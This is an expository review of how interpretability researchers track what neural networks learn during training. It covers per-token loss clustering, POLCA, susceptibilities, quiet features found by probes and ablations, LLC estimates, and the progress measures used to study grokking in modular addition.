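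Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, each of which required computing the parity of a different set of bits. The loss on each subtask dropped suddenly, while the average over all subtasks declined smoothly. This shows that a smooth loss curve can be an average of many sudden drops, but natural language may not divide into skills so neatly.

### Tokens that need several skills

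The formula for p_k assumes that each token depends on a single skill. Michaud and colleagues called such tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on one gene, and tokens that depend on several skills polygenic. They measured the losses of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings) on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, but more typically it fell at several sizes, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic.

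The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. They had one model of each size, so some of the jumps could be noise. Gradual improvement could also mean that the model learns nothing discrete. The comparison is also between models of different sizes, so it provides little direct evidence about how a model changes during training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from training checkpoints that language models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that use them. If so, a model's prediction of a token that requires a composite task would improve more than once.

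Polygenic tokens, which need more than one skill to predict, are hard to cluster by their loss curves. A model might learn to add the digits in a column at step 500, which lowers the loss on every answer digit by 2 nats, and learn to carry at step 2,000, which lowers it by a further 0.1 nat on digits that involve a carry. The curves with and without carries would be almost identical, and an algorithm that compares whole curves would probably put them in one cluster. More skills make clustering harder. With ten skills, a token could need any of 1,023 combinations, and each skill appears in 512 of them, so the tokens that need a given skill could be scattered over hundreds of differently shaped curves.

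Clustering tokens by another signal does not remove the problem. Michaud and colleagues clustered tokens by the gradients of their losses (the directions in which moving the weights would change each loss fastest), and said their assumption of one skill per token was probably unrealistic. Gordon and colleagues likewise put each token in at most one of their 510 susceptibility clusters, even though in their theory each token's row adds up responses to many patterns. They compared the clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that describe a model's internal activity on each token as a combination of several features. About half of the clusters, 259, had a matching feature. They warn against reading too much into this rate, because a token that follows several patterns may be in a cluster for one pattern and match a feature for another.

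### Changes in opposite directions

In text, a colon often precedes the word "the" or a line break. Suppose the two are equally common and a model gives each a probability of 0.5. If a change to the weights raises the probability of "the" to 0.6 and lowers that of the line break to 0.4, the loss falls by 0.18 on "the" and rises by 0.22 on the line break. The average loss rises by only 0.02, about a tenth the size of either change.

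At the best compromise between two continuations, the slopes of the two losses cancel in the average. A small shift away from that point therefore changes each loss in proportion to the size of the shift, but changes the average only in proportion to the square of that size. In this example, halving the shift roughly halves the individual changes and cuts the change in the average to a quarter.

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) identified the colon case, among others, in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, though most of their experiments used images. They trained a classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, tracked the loss on every training image, and picked out the images whose loss had risen or fallen most after a given step. These often formed pairs of groups, such as planes against a blue sky and other things against a blue sky. When the network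 relies more on blue sky as a sign of a plane, its loss falls on the first group and rises on the second.

The losses on the two groups swung in opposite directions by growing amounts, but the swings were barely visible in the overall loss until it spiked. Milder versions of this seem widespread, since the loss rose on about half of all training images at every step. Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the selected images into groups by eye, and the swings were less regular when they trained on small random batches, as engineers normally do. Even so, their results show that a steady overall loss is poor evidence that a network's use of a feature is stable.

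A language model can also get worse at a specific task while it improves overall. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested models on sentences that mention two people, name one of them again as the giver of something, and stop just before the recipient. If Mary and John are in a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the next word should be "Mary". At step 2,000 of training, Pythia-160M gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in only 31.7 per cent of cases, well below chance, though its accuracy later recovered. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, its loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68. Accuracy also fell below chance in all nine further training runs, which used different random seeds, data orders or starting weights.

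Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to attention heads that copied the repeated name before other heads had learned to suppress it. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name, the correct name's score rose by 0.80 relative to the wrong name's. The copying therefore had a measurable effect on behaviour that did not show in the aggregate loss at the time.

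Even the per-token loss on "Mary" might not have revealed the problem. At step 2,000, the model gave the correct name an average probability of 0.0118 and the repeated name 0.0238. A probability of 0.0118 corresponds to a loss of about 4.4, whereas a model that assigned equal probability to all of Pythia's 50,000 or so tokens would have a loss of 10.8. The loss on the correct name can therefore fall a long way while the model comes to give the wrong name a higher probability. A researcher would also have to measure the probability of "John" to see this, and a method that records only the loss on the actual next token doesn't measure it.

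### Splitting a change in loss by direction

When a single token's loss mixes several effects, researchers can try to separate them by where in the weights they come from. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced loss change allocation, which divides each change in the aggregate loss among the individual weights. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, and Δwᵢ is the distance that weight moves in one training step, then

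ΔL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ · Δwᵢ

Each term is one weight's share of the change. A negative share means the weight's movement helped lower the loss. For greater accuracy, Lan and colleagues also measured the slopes partway through each step, which kept the total error over training below 1 per cent.

"LCA: Loss Change Allocation for Neural Network Training" reports that much of the weights' effect on the loss cancels out. In a residual network (a common type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, only 50.7 per cent of the weights moved in a way that lowered the loss in an average step. Over training as a whole, the movements of the first and last layers raised the loss, and the other layers more than made up for it. The fall in the aggregate loss is therefore the net result of many larger contributions of opposite sign.

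Kangaslahti and colleagues adapted this idea to individual tokens and to directions that combine many weights. They called their method Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

The first step is to choose the directions. At regular intervals during training, the researchers computed the Hessian of the aggregate loss and took the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. They excluded previously chosen directions from each new computation, so all the directions were at right angles. In the addition experiment, they added one direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50. They chose sharply curved directions because they expected gradients to vary most between examples there, as they might at a boundary between two kinds of prediction.

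Next, they split the change in each token's loss between consecutive measurements. The share that belongs to direction b is approximately

(slope of the token's loss along b) × (movement of the weights along b)

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along each of two directions, and a token's loss has a slope of −2 along one and +1.5 along the other. The first movement lowers the token's loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.15. The token's ordinary loss curve falls by only 0.05, while the two separate curves show both changes. Adding up the shares over training gives a curve for every token in every direction, called its projected loss.

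Finally, they clustered the tokens separately for each direction, again with HDBSCAN. This lets a polygenic token belong to a cluster for its digit position in one direction and to a cluster for carrying in another.

### How well it works on addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues measured success by homogeneity, the share of a cluster's tokens that involve a carry. For each method, the table gives the most homogeneous cluster, that cluster's recall (the share of all carry tokens it contains, excluding outliers), and the share of clusters that had a "hidden breakthrough", a sudden change after the average loss had flattened.

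| What they clustered | Best carry homogeneity | Recall | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0 |
| Change in exact loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0 |
| LCA | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.019 |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.031 |
| POLCA, Hessians in shuffled order | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.304 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.355 |

If the digits are random, 45 per cent of sums carry into the tens column and 49.5 per cent into the hundreds. A cluster containing every tens and hundreds digit would therefore have a homogeneity of about 0.47, only slightly below the 0.514 for exact loss. POLCA's best cluster, at 0.973, consists almost entirely of carries, and its next two reached 0.946 and 0.903. The curvature correction matters little, since POLCA still reached 0.948 without it.

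The comparison with LCA is less even. Lan and colleagues' method covers all the weights, but Kangaslahti and colleagues applied it only to the 50 weights that were largest at the end of training. The methods that split the loss also produce a separate clustering for each direction or weight, so they have many more chances to find a good one than a single clustering of the exact losses does.

The random directions are the most informative control. They reached a homogeneity of 0.902, so most of the improvement seems to come from splitting the loss at all, and much less from choosing sharply curved directions. The choice of directions matters a great deal for the hidden breakthroughs, which almost vanish with random ones. The researchers located a breakthrough at the point where a curve's slope changed fastest, and they counted a cluster if this point came after step 1,000 on average. Even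 a curve that hardly moves has such a point, so the count does not show that the late changes were large, only that they were much more common along the directions from the Hessian than along random ones.

### Clusters in English text

The same researchers trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions. They dropped four of the directions because the average loss rose along them. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster that the researchers could describe with one or two parts of speech.

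One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, a cluster of appositive noun phrases (such as "the capital" in "Paris, the capital") and a cluster of similar phrases in lists moved in opposite directions. The two constructions look alike up to the comma, so a change that helps the model predict one could easily make it worse at predicting the other. Clustering the exact losses found only a simpler skill, completing nouns that the tokenizer had split, and showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

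These results are suggestive but weaker than those on addition. Nobody knows the true list of skills for Wikipedia, so homogeneity can't be computed. The researchers also did not run ablations to test whether the tokens in a cluster depend on the same part of the network.

### What POLCA leaves out

POLCA filters out a lot of data before clustering. Kangaslahti and colleagues had reasons for each filter, but each can discard a real mechanism, and two do so because they reintroduce averaging.

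They dropped every direction along which the mean loss rose over training, because the sharpest directions often reflect oscillation in the weights rather than learning. But if the loss along a direction falls by 1 nat on each of 10 tokens and rises by 0.002 nats on each of the other 9,990, the mean rises by about 0.001 nats. They would then drop that direction, and with it the evidence of a mechanism that greatly improved ten predictions.

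For each remaining direction, they dropped the tokens whose loss rose. This removed an average of 2,361 of 5,000 tokens in the addition experiment and 6,656 of 12,600 in the Wikipedia experiment. They took the first figure to suggest that any one direction is irrelevant to learning many of the examples. That may well be true of some tokens, but others could be the half of an opposing pair whose loss rises, like the line break after a colon. Clustering the dropped tokens separately would take little compute, because their curves have already been calculated, and it could reveal what a mechanism makes less likely.

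HDBSCAN then discards outliers. The researchers set the minimum cluster size to 150 tokens for addition and 300 for Wikipedia, which is at least 5 per cent of the tokens left after the previous filter. A skill that affects ten tokens could never form its own cluster, however clear their curves. Lowering the minimum would allow it, but more clusters would then arise by chance.

The addition model has about 9.5 million weights, so the 50 chosen directions cover very little of the space in which it can move and miss anything that happens outside them. The Hessian is also an average over the data. If ten tokens in 10,000 have a curvature of 500 along some direction and the rest have none, the average curvature is 0.5, which is lower than in a direction where every token has a curvature of 1. Rosenfeld and Risteski did find that small groups with strong opposing signals had exceptionally high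 curvature along the sharpest direction, so some rare groups are still included. But a rare mechanism with a modest effect on the curvature is much more likely to be left out.

Susceptibilities give more weight to flat directions, so the two methods might complement each other. Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice of directions an open question, partly because a single eigenvector could mix several concepts. POLCA also needs frequent checkpoints. Even on Wikipedia, Kangaslahti's team measured the losses every 200 steps, whereas the public Pythia checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart.

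### Averages of susceptibilities

Susceptibilities are available for every token, but researchers often summarise them by dataset, word or type of token, which brings back the same problems. In the extreme case, a head's average susceptibility over all tokens in the training data is zero whatever the head does, because a token's susceptibility depends on its loss minus the aggregate loss, and this difference averages to zero.

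Baker and colleagues proved that a head's susceptibility to a dataset is the average of its per-token susceptibilities, apart from a constant factor. For one head and about 163,000 tokens of computer code, the positive values added up to 171,561 and the negative ones to −145,342. The sum was 26,219, so about 92 per cent of the combined magnitude cancelled. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the head had little to do with code.

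Averaging over all occurrences of one word can hide as much. The same head's average susceptibility for "to" describes neither of the word's uses, because the susceptibilities were positive in ordinary English and negative in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which "to" is part of the command for an arrow.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues averaged susceptibilities over eight broad types of token, such as word endings, numbers and spaces. These averages are useful for following a known pattern through training. But plotting the individual tokens showed that spaces at the end of a long run of spaces formed their own group, ordered roughly by the run's length. This suggested that the model counts spaces, which nobody had noticed before and a single average for all spaces would have hidden. After finding this, the researchers computed separate averages for runs of different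 lengths. Averaging within a cluster is safer because its members have similar rows, although that similarity is measured after row-centring has removed the response that all heads share.

One average remains even if a researcher keeps every per-token value, because a component's excess loss φ_C is itself a mean over tokens. The part of a token's susceptibility that is specific to the component is −Cov_C[φ_C, ℓ_x − L], where ℓ_x is the loss on token x. Writing φ_C as a mean over N tokens gives

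Cov_C[φ_C, ℓ_x] = (1/N) · Σ_y Cov_C[ℓ_y, ℓ_x]

The susceptibility thus averages how the loss on x varies with the loss on every other token y. Suppose a head contributes to two mechanisms, one that affects 10 tokens out of 10,000 and another that affects 1,000. Losses on tokens in the same group have a covariance of 1, and losses on tokens in different groups have a covariance of 0. The average is then 0.001 for a token in the small group and 0.1 for a token in the large group. Rescaling the head's column multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so the rare mechanism's value stays a hundred times smaller. If the loss on x rises with the losses on 500 tokens and falls equally with the losses on another 500, these effects cancel and the average is zero.

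The influence matrix avoids this average by keeping each pair's covariance separate. Researchers can compute it for a single head from the draws they already use for that head's susceptibilities, if they recorded the loss on each token at each draw. For 10,000 tokens, the matrix has 100 million entries per head, compared with 10,000 susceptibilities.

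## Features that form before the loss falls

Part of a mechanism can form without showing up in even a complete record of per-token losses. A network may compute something useful, such as the carry in a sum, long before this improves any of its predictions. The losses then hardly change until the rest of the mechanism has formed.

### Why a useful part may not help yet

A network may need to compute several features before its loss falls. When it adds two binary numbers, for example, each output bit depends on the two input bits in its column and the carry from the previous column. The output is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1. If all three are equally likely to be 0 or 1, any two of them leave the output at even odds, so a network that uses only two has a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69), the same as one that uses none. A network could therefore learn to compute two of the bits without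 any change in its loss, which would then fall to zero when it learned the third.

In the lowest columns, carries are less common, so partial knowledge does help. With random inputs, the probability of a carry is 1/4 into the second column, 3/8 into the third and 7/16 into the fourth. A network that used both input bits but ignored the carry would have losses of 0.56, 0.66 and 0.69 in these columns.

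A part can also exist before later layers "read" it, meaning before their outputs depend on it. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a vector called the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. If a head writes the carry into the residual stream along a direction that all later weights map to zero, the carry has no effect on the predictions.

### Sparse parity

Training can build part of a mechanism before that part helps. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explained how this happens for sparse parity. The input is a string of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, which the network has to identify. A guess that gets all but one of the k right is no more correlated with the label than a random guess.

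Many kinds of network trained on this task, including small transformers, and almost all of them went through a long period without visible progress before the error fell quickly. Two results suggest that training was not just searching at random until it got lucky. A random search would be most likely to succeed at the very start, but none of a million runs succeeded then. Runs that shared their starting weights but saw different data also tended to succeed at about the same time.

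The gradient in fact contains a weak signal from the first step. Take a single neuron that outputs the weighted sum of five inputs if this is positive and zero otherwise. Let all its weights start at 1, let the label y be x₁x₂, and let the loss be −y times the output. The slope of the average loss with respect to weight i is

−E[ y · xᵢ · (1 if the inputs sum to more than zero, otherwise 0) ]

For the first weight, y · x₁ equals x₂, because x₁² is 1. A single input is quite strongly correlated with the sign of the sum, and the slope is −0.1875. For the third weight, y · x₃ is the product of three inputs. Its correlation with the sign of the sum is weaker and negative, and the slope is +0.0625. Gradient descent therefore increases the two relevant weights and slightly reduces the other three. Barak and colleagues call the difference in the strength of these correlations a Fourier gap. The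 gap shrinks with the input length n, in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), but the signal can accumulate over many steps.

They also analysed an idealised network in which the growth of the relevant weights can be calculated exactly. Its output is the product of k weighted sums, each with one relevant input. If k is 3 and the three relevant weights all equal a, the average loss is −a³ and each weight grows at the rate a². Starting from 0.1, the weights reach 0.2 at time 5, 0.4 at time 7.5 and 0.8 at time 8.75. The loss at these four points is −0.001, −0.008, −0.064 and −0.512. The first doubling takes 57 per cent of the time needed to grow from 0.1 to 0.8 but accounts for 1.4 per cent of the fall in the loss.

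For networks of this kind with k of at least 3, they proved that when the input is long, the error rate stays above 49 per cent for nearly all of the training time. In their experiments, the weights showed progress that the loss did not. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the loss stayed flat, and it behaved differently when they trained on noise.

The proofs cover only the idealised network, or particular starting weights with very large batches, but the experiments succeeded under much broader conditions. In two of the wider networks with a polynomial activation function, the error fell steadily from the beginning, without a plateau.

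### Quiet and loud features

Growing weights do not show that a network already computes anything recognisable. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked directly for the intermediate results of a computation. They trained transformers on ten tasks. Five were graph tasks, namely breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest paths, minimum spanning trees and topological ordering. The other five were adding binary numbers, multiplying them, finding the majority among the majority bits of four groups (majority of majorities), finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum (maximum subarray), and choosing as many non-overlapping activities as possible (activity selection). Each network saw its training data at most once, so the plateaus in the loss did not come from memorising examples.

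In six of the ten tasks, the best validation loss for a given amount of computation changed slowly at first and then fell sharply. The slow phase was nearly flat for addition, majority of majorities, activity selection and maximum subarray, but sloped visibly for multiplication and breadth-first search. The plateau also depends on the length of the problem, since maximum subarray had none with sequences of eight numbers.

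The researchers looked for intermediate results using linear probes, simple models trained to predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. They trained a separate probe for each position and layer on 10,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 new ones. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

The researchers call a feature quiet if the probes can predict it during the slow phase, and loud if the probes can predict it only during or after the sharp fall. The carry was quiet in addition and multiplication, and the queue of vertices waiting to be explored was quiet in breadth-first search. In maximum subarray, the sign of the previous number was quiet, while the largest sum ending at the current number was loud. Features did not always appear in the order a standard algorithm would compute them.

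Many quiet features faded again after the transition, as shown by a rise in the probes' losses. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to other representations, but they didn't investigate this. The curves that show the fading compare separate training runs with different computing budgets, so they do not follow a feature within a single network.

### What the ablations show

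To test whether the networks use these features, Naidu and colleagues removed them from the residual stream. If x is the vector at some position, and the probe predicts a binary feature from w·x + b, they replaced x with

x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) · w

This is the smallest change that leaves the probe at exactly 50 per cent. As a control, they removed random directions and averaged over 32 trials.

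| Task (length) | Feature removed | Loss before | Loss after | After removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (16) | carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻² | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition (32) | carry | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.0 × 10⁻² | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition (64) | carry | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.6 × 10⁻² | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Addition (16) | first operand | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition (32) | first operand | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
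| Addition (64) | first operand | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Multiplication (16) | carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Multiplication (16) | first operand | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Maximum subarray (64) | previous number negative | 0.0046 | 0.014 | 0.0063 |
| Breadth-first search (11) | queue | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

The carry matters to these networks. Removing it from 16-bit addition raises the loss by a factor of about 40 million, while removing a random direction has almost no effect. Even so, the resulting loss of 0.031 corresponds to a typical probability of 97 per cent for the correct bit, so most of the information needed for the sum survives. Removing the first operand (the bit of the first number that the next column needs) has much less consistent effects. It does nothing at 16 bits, makes the network worse than random guessing at 32, and has a small effect at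 64. The first operand's inclusion in a table of quiet features is also odd, since the same researchers list it as a loud feature of 16-bit addition.

Naidu and colleagues do not state which checkpoints they ablated. For addition, the losses before ablation were below 10⁻⁹, while guessing every bit would give a loss of about 0.69, so the networks had almost certainly left the plateau long before. The stage of training is less certain for the other tasks, but their losses are also low.

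The addition results therefore show that finished networks use the carry, but not that networks on the plateau do. If the carry is quiet, removing it during the plateau should barely change the loss. The ablations also cannot show that the early carry caused the later fall in loss, particularly since many quiet features fade and the finished network may use a new representation. Researchers could test for this causal link by removing the carry throughout the plateau, continuing training, and checking whether the loss falls later than usual.

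### Changing the plateau by changing attention

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on sequences of 16 numbers. The first output had to copy the first number, and each later output had to be the sum of two neighbouring numbers, modulo 17. The correct solution requires the head to attend to particular positions, so they measured progress as the share of attention on those positions.

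The share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably although the loss barely fell. Multiplying the attention on these positions by ten from the start of training made the network learn faster, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the loss plateau last much longer.

When a new network was given the finished attention weights and embeddings and only its remaining layers were trained, the plateau disappeared. Starting from the finished MLP layer or the finished embeddings alone did not remove it, so the slow part of the task was learning where to attend. This is better evidence than a probe alone because changing the attention changed when the loss fell. However, the evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks.

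Gopalani and Hu found a possible counterpart in language models. During the plateau, their small network repeated the same output, and its internal vectors at different positions became almost parallel. The vectors of several Pythia models also became nearly parallel within a few steps of training. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, the vectors' average cosine similarity (1 for parallel vectors) fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These results show that the early repetition also occurs in large models, but they do not show that features form there while the loss is flat.

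### What a linear probe can show

A probe can succeed because of what it computes itself, and the carry is a good example. A carry enters the third column exactly when

2(x₂ + y₂) + (x₁ + y₁) ≥ 4

where x₁ and y₁ are the input bits in the first column, and x₂ and y₂ those in the second. The same kind of formula works for every column, with weights that double each time. This is a weighted sum compared with a threshold, which is just what a linear probe computes. If attention had merely collected the lower input bits at one position, a probe could work out the carry from them even though the network had not.

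The comparison with random weights does not rule out that the probe itself computes the carry, because a network with random weights may not bring the right input bits together. A successful probe would still show that training had changed something during the plateau, but the network might have learned only to route the inputs, not to compute a carry. The result would be more convincing if the probe predicted the carry better than one trained directly on the input bits.

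*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) reviews other reasons to be cautious about probes. Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that a probe's accuracy shows only that a property can be extracted, and they found that accuracy did not correlate with how much the network's task depended on the property. Voita and Titov reported a probe that reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on a real task and 91.9 per cent on a control task with randomly assigned labels. Such memorisation is less of a worry for binary addition, because the test sums are new.

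Truong's own experiment raises a further problem for methods that cluster tokens. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, 15 measurements of a checkpoint helped to predict, within a training run, how it would respond to a temporary increase in weight decay, which shrinks the weights. But when Truong used the measurements to match checkpoints from different runs, the apparent improvement was 16.1 per cent, and 30 per cent of the placebo tests did at least as well. Information that a trained decoder can extract may therefore have little influence on which points lie close together. A feature could be present in a table of susceptibilities and still have little effect on the clusters.

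### Whether the curve is really flat

In ordinary gradient descent with very small steps, the loss cannot stay flat while the weights move. If the gradient has length g, the weights move at speed g and the loss falls at rate g². With a gradient of length 0.001 for 1,000 units of time, the weights could travel a distance of 1 while the loss fell by only 0.001, a drop that is easily lost in the noise.

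Modern optimisers rescale the gradient, so the weights can take a large step even where the loss is nearly flat. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) proves that this can happen with polar updates, which move a weight matrix equally far in every direction that its gradient contains. If the output layer's scale is small enough, features form while the loss stays within about 1 per cent of its starting level. In a numerical example, the features have formed by step 13, but at step 6,091 the loss has fallen by only 3 per cent of its initial reference level. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists sparse parity and regression on another network's outputs as settings where researchers have proved that training makes progress the loss does not show.

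A more serious objection is that the average loss may be flat while the loss on some outputs falls. When Gopalani and Hu trained a network to sum neighbouring numbers, it learned the first output early, since that output only requires copying a number. The loss on that output fell while the network still did poorly on most of the others. Their networks found similar partial solutions to several other tasks, such as getting the first digit of a sum right.

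This could also explain some of Naidu and colleagues' quiet features. On the addition task, probes first succeeded at early positions, which hold the lowest columns and where partial knowledge helps most. If a network had fully learned two of the 17 output bits in 16-bit addition and guessed the rest, its average loss would be about 0.61 instead of 0.69. The researchers plotted the probes' losses separately for different parts of the sequence, but plotted the network's loss only as an average. Comparing the two position by position would show which features were quiet even on the tokens whose prediction depends on them. Until someone does this, the quiet carry is weaker evidence against per-token losses than against the aggregate loss.

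### What loss curves and LLCs would register

A feature may have no clear effect on the loss for any token until the rest of its mechanism forms. Clustering the loss curves could then find the right tokens but give the wrong date for the feature. It could also merge several parts of the mechanism into one, because they all begin to affect the loss at the same time. Splitting the loss by direction, as POLCA does, would help only if movements with opposite effects on the loss were cancelling out. A feature that faded before any other part of the network used it would never appear in the losses.

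An LLC estimate for a head can miss a feature that forms before later weights use it. Suppose the head writes a value v, a later weight r multiplies it, and the loss is ½(rv)². If r is 0, the loss is 0 whatever v is. Varying only the head's weights cannot change the loss, so the head's LLC estimate is 0 both before and after the feature forms.

Varying all the weights also moves r. With Baker and colleagues' sampling settings, and ignoring the rest of the network, the estimated LLC is about 0.0002 when v is 0 and about 0.045 when v is 1. The LLC of the whole network could therefore reflect a feature that the rest of the network does not use yet. The exact LLC is 1/2 in both cases, and only a logarithmic factor in the volume differs, so the difference between the estimates comes from the finite spread of the draws. It would also be hard to notice among contributions from millions of other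 weights.

The existing evidence links the LLC mainly to completed changes. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) notes that measures of complexity often rise while the loss is falling between plateaus, and that turning points in the LLC match structures that have just finished forming. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) found that an LLC calculated from training data alone can follow the validation loss in grokking, where a network generalises only some time after fitting its training data. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition.

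### Whether a susceptibility responds to an unread part

The head's susceptibility is computed from draws in which only the head's weights vary and every later weight keeps its trained value. If no later weight reads the head's output, these draws change neither the aggregate loss nor any token's loss. The covariance in the estimator is then zero, and so is the average excess loss that multiplies the remaining term. The head's susceptibility to every token is therefore exactly zero, as it would be if the head computed nothing.

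The susceptibility is still very small if later weights read the part weakly. Near a minimum, if the pull is strong enough to determine how far the draws spread, the susceptibility is proportional to ε⁴, where ε is the strength with which later weights read the part and 1 is full strength. At a tenth of full strength, the susceptibility is one ten-thousandth of its full value. The part's direct effect on a token's prediction is proportional to ε and falls only to a tenth, so the part could show up in per-token losses before it showed up in the head's susceptibility. Rescaling the head's column would compensate if the head did nothing else, but it would also magnify the noise.

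Elliott and Murfet's theory requires a minimum, but a network on a plateau may not be near one. In the parity example, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. If the average loss has a slope along the head's weights, the susceptibility can be proportional to ε² instead. Some draws may also have a lower loss than the trained network, which can make an LLC estimate negative.

The part may be easier to detect from the component that will later read it. Suppose v is 1 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest, r is 0, and v alone gives no information about the output bit. Moving r away from 0 then disturbs the predictions only where v is 1. The average loss on those tokens rises with the aggregate loss, so the reading component has a more negative susceptibility to them than to the other tokens. Before the feature formed, the two susceptibilities would have been the same.

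This depends on how the network represents the feature. If v is +1 or −1 instead, moving r disturbs every prediction by the same amount, and the loss on each token rises when r moves one way and falls when it moves the other. The aggregate loss is the same in both directions, so the covariances cancel. The researchers must also measure the reading component. In the small-model studies, it would have to be a later attention head, because the researchers did not measure the output weights.

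Nobody seems to have published a test of susceptibilities on a quiet feature. The nearest study is *Embryology of a Language Model*, in which Wang and colleagues examined a small model at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. The induction circuit, which formed between the first and third of these checkpoints, would be a suitable test case because its induction heads read what earlier heads write. But the checkpoints are thousands of steps apart, so they cannot show whether the earlier heads' susceptibilities changed before the induction heads began to read those heads' output.

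Researchers could test this more directly in a small addition network. They could take closely spaced checkpoints from the plateau, confirm with a probe that the carry is present, and check that the loss on each output bit has not yet fallen. They could then measure the susceptibilities of the head that writes the carry and of the layers that later read it. If the calculation above is right, the head's susceptibilities should stay near zero until the carry begins to affect the output, while those of the layers may change earlier.

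## Changes after the loss has levelled off

Training usually continues long after the loss has stopped falling quickly, and the weights keep changing. The loss can stay nearly constant while the network replaces one solution with another that fits the training data about as well. It can also do so while unused weights shrink towards zero, or while a function moves from one attention head to another.

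Sometimes the loss does change, but too little to notice. If a model raises the probability of the correct token from 0.99 to 0.999, the probability left for wrong tokens falls tenfold, but the loss falls only from 0.010 to 0.001. Plotting each token's loss on a logarithmic scale would show this change, but methods that compare raw losses would give it very little weight.

### Grokking in modular addition

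The best-understood late change is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only generalises to new data much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training sum right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

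The researchers then worked out how the finished network adds. It converts each number into positions on several circles, stored as sines and cosines, and combines them using trigonometric identities. The score for a possible answer c to the sum a + b is approximately

score(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each cosine is largest when c is the correct answer. On a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high, but adding the cosines from several circles gives the correct answer a clear lead. This network used five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of them from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

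From this analysis the researchers built two special losses, which they could compute at every earlier checkpoint:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) remain in the scores. It falls as the trigonometric mechanism becomes able to do the task by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on the mechanism instead of on memorised answers.

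The excluded loss can change while the training loss doesn't. Suppose, for example, that memorisation gives the correct answer a score of 15 and all 112 wrong answers score 0, so the loss is about 0.00003. Later, memorisation contributes 5 and the mechanism 10. The total is still 15, so the training loss is the same, but the excluded loss, which leaves out the mechanism's contribution, has risen to 0.56. When the mechanism contributes all 15, the excluded loss is 4.7, the same as for guessing.

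Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases:

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Clean-up (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

The mechanism formed over 8,000 epochs, while the training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss fell only later, during clean-up, when the network was removing what it had memorised. Someone relying on the test loss would therefore detect the change but date it thousands of epochs too late.

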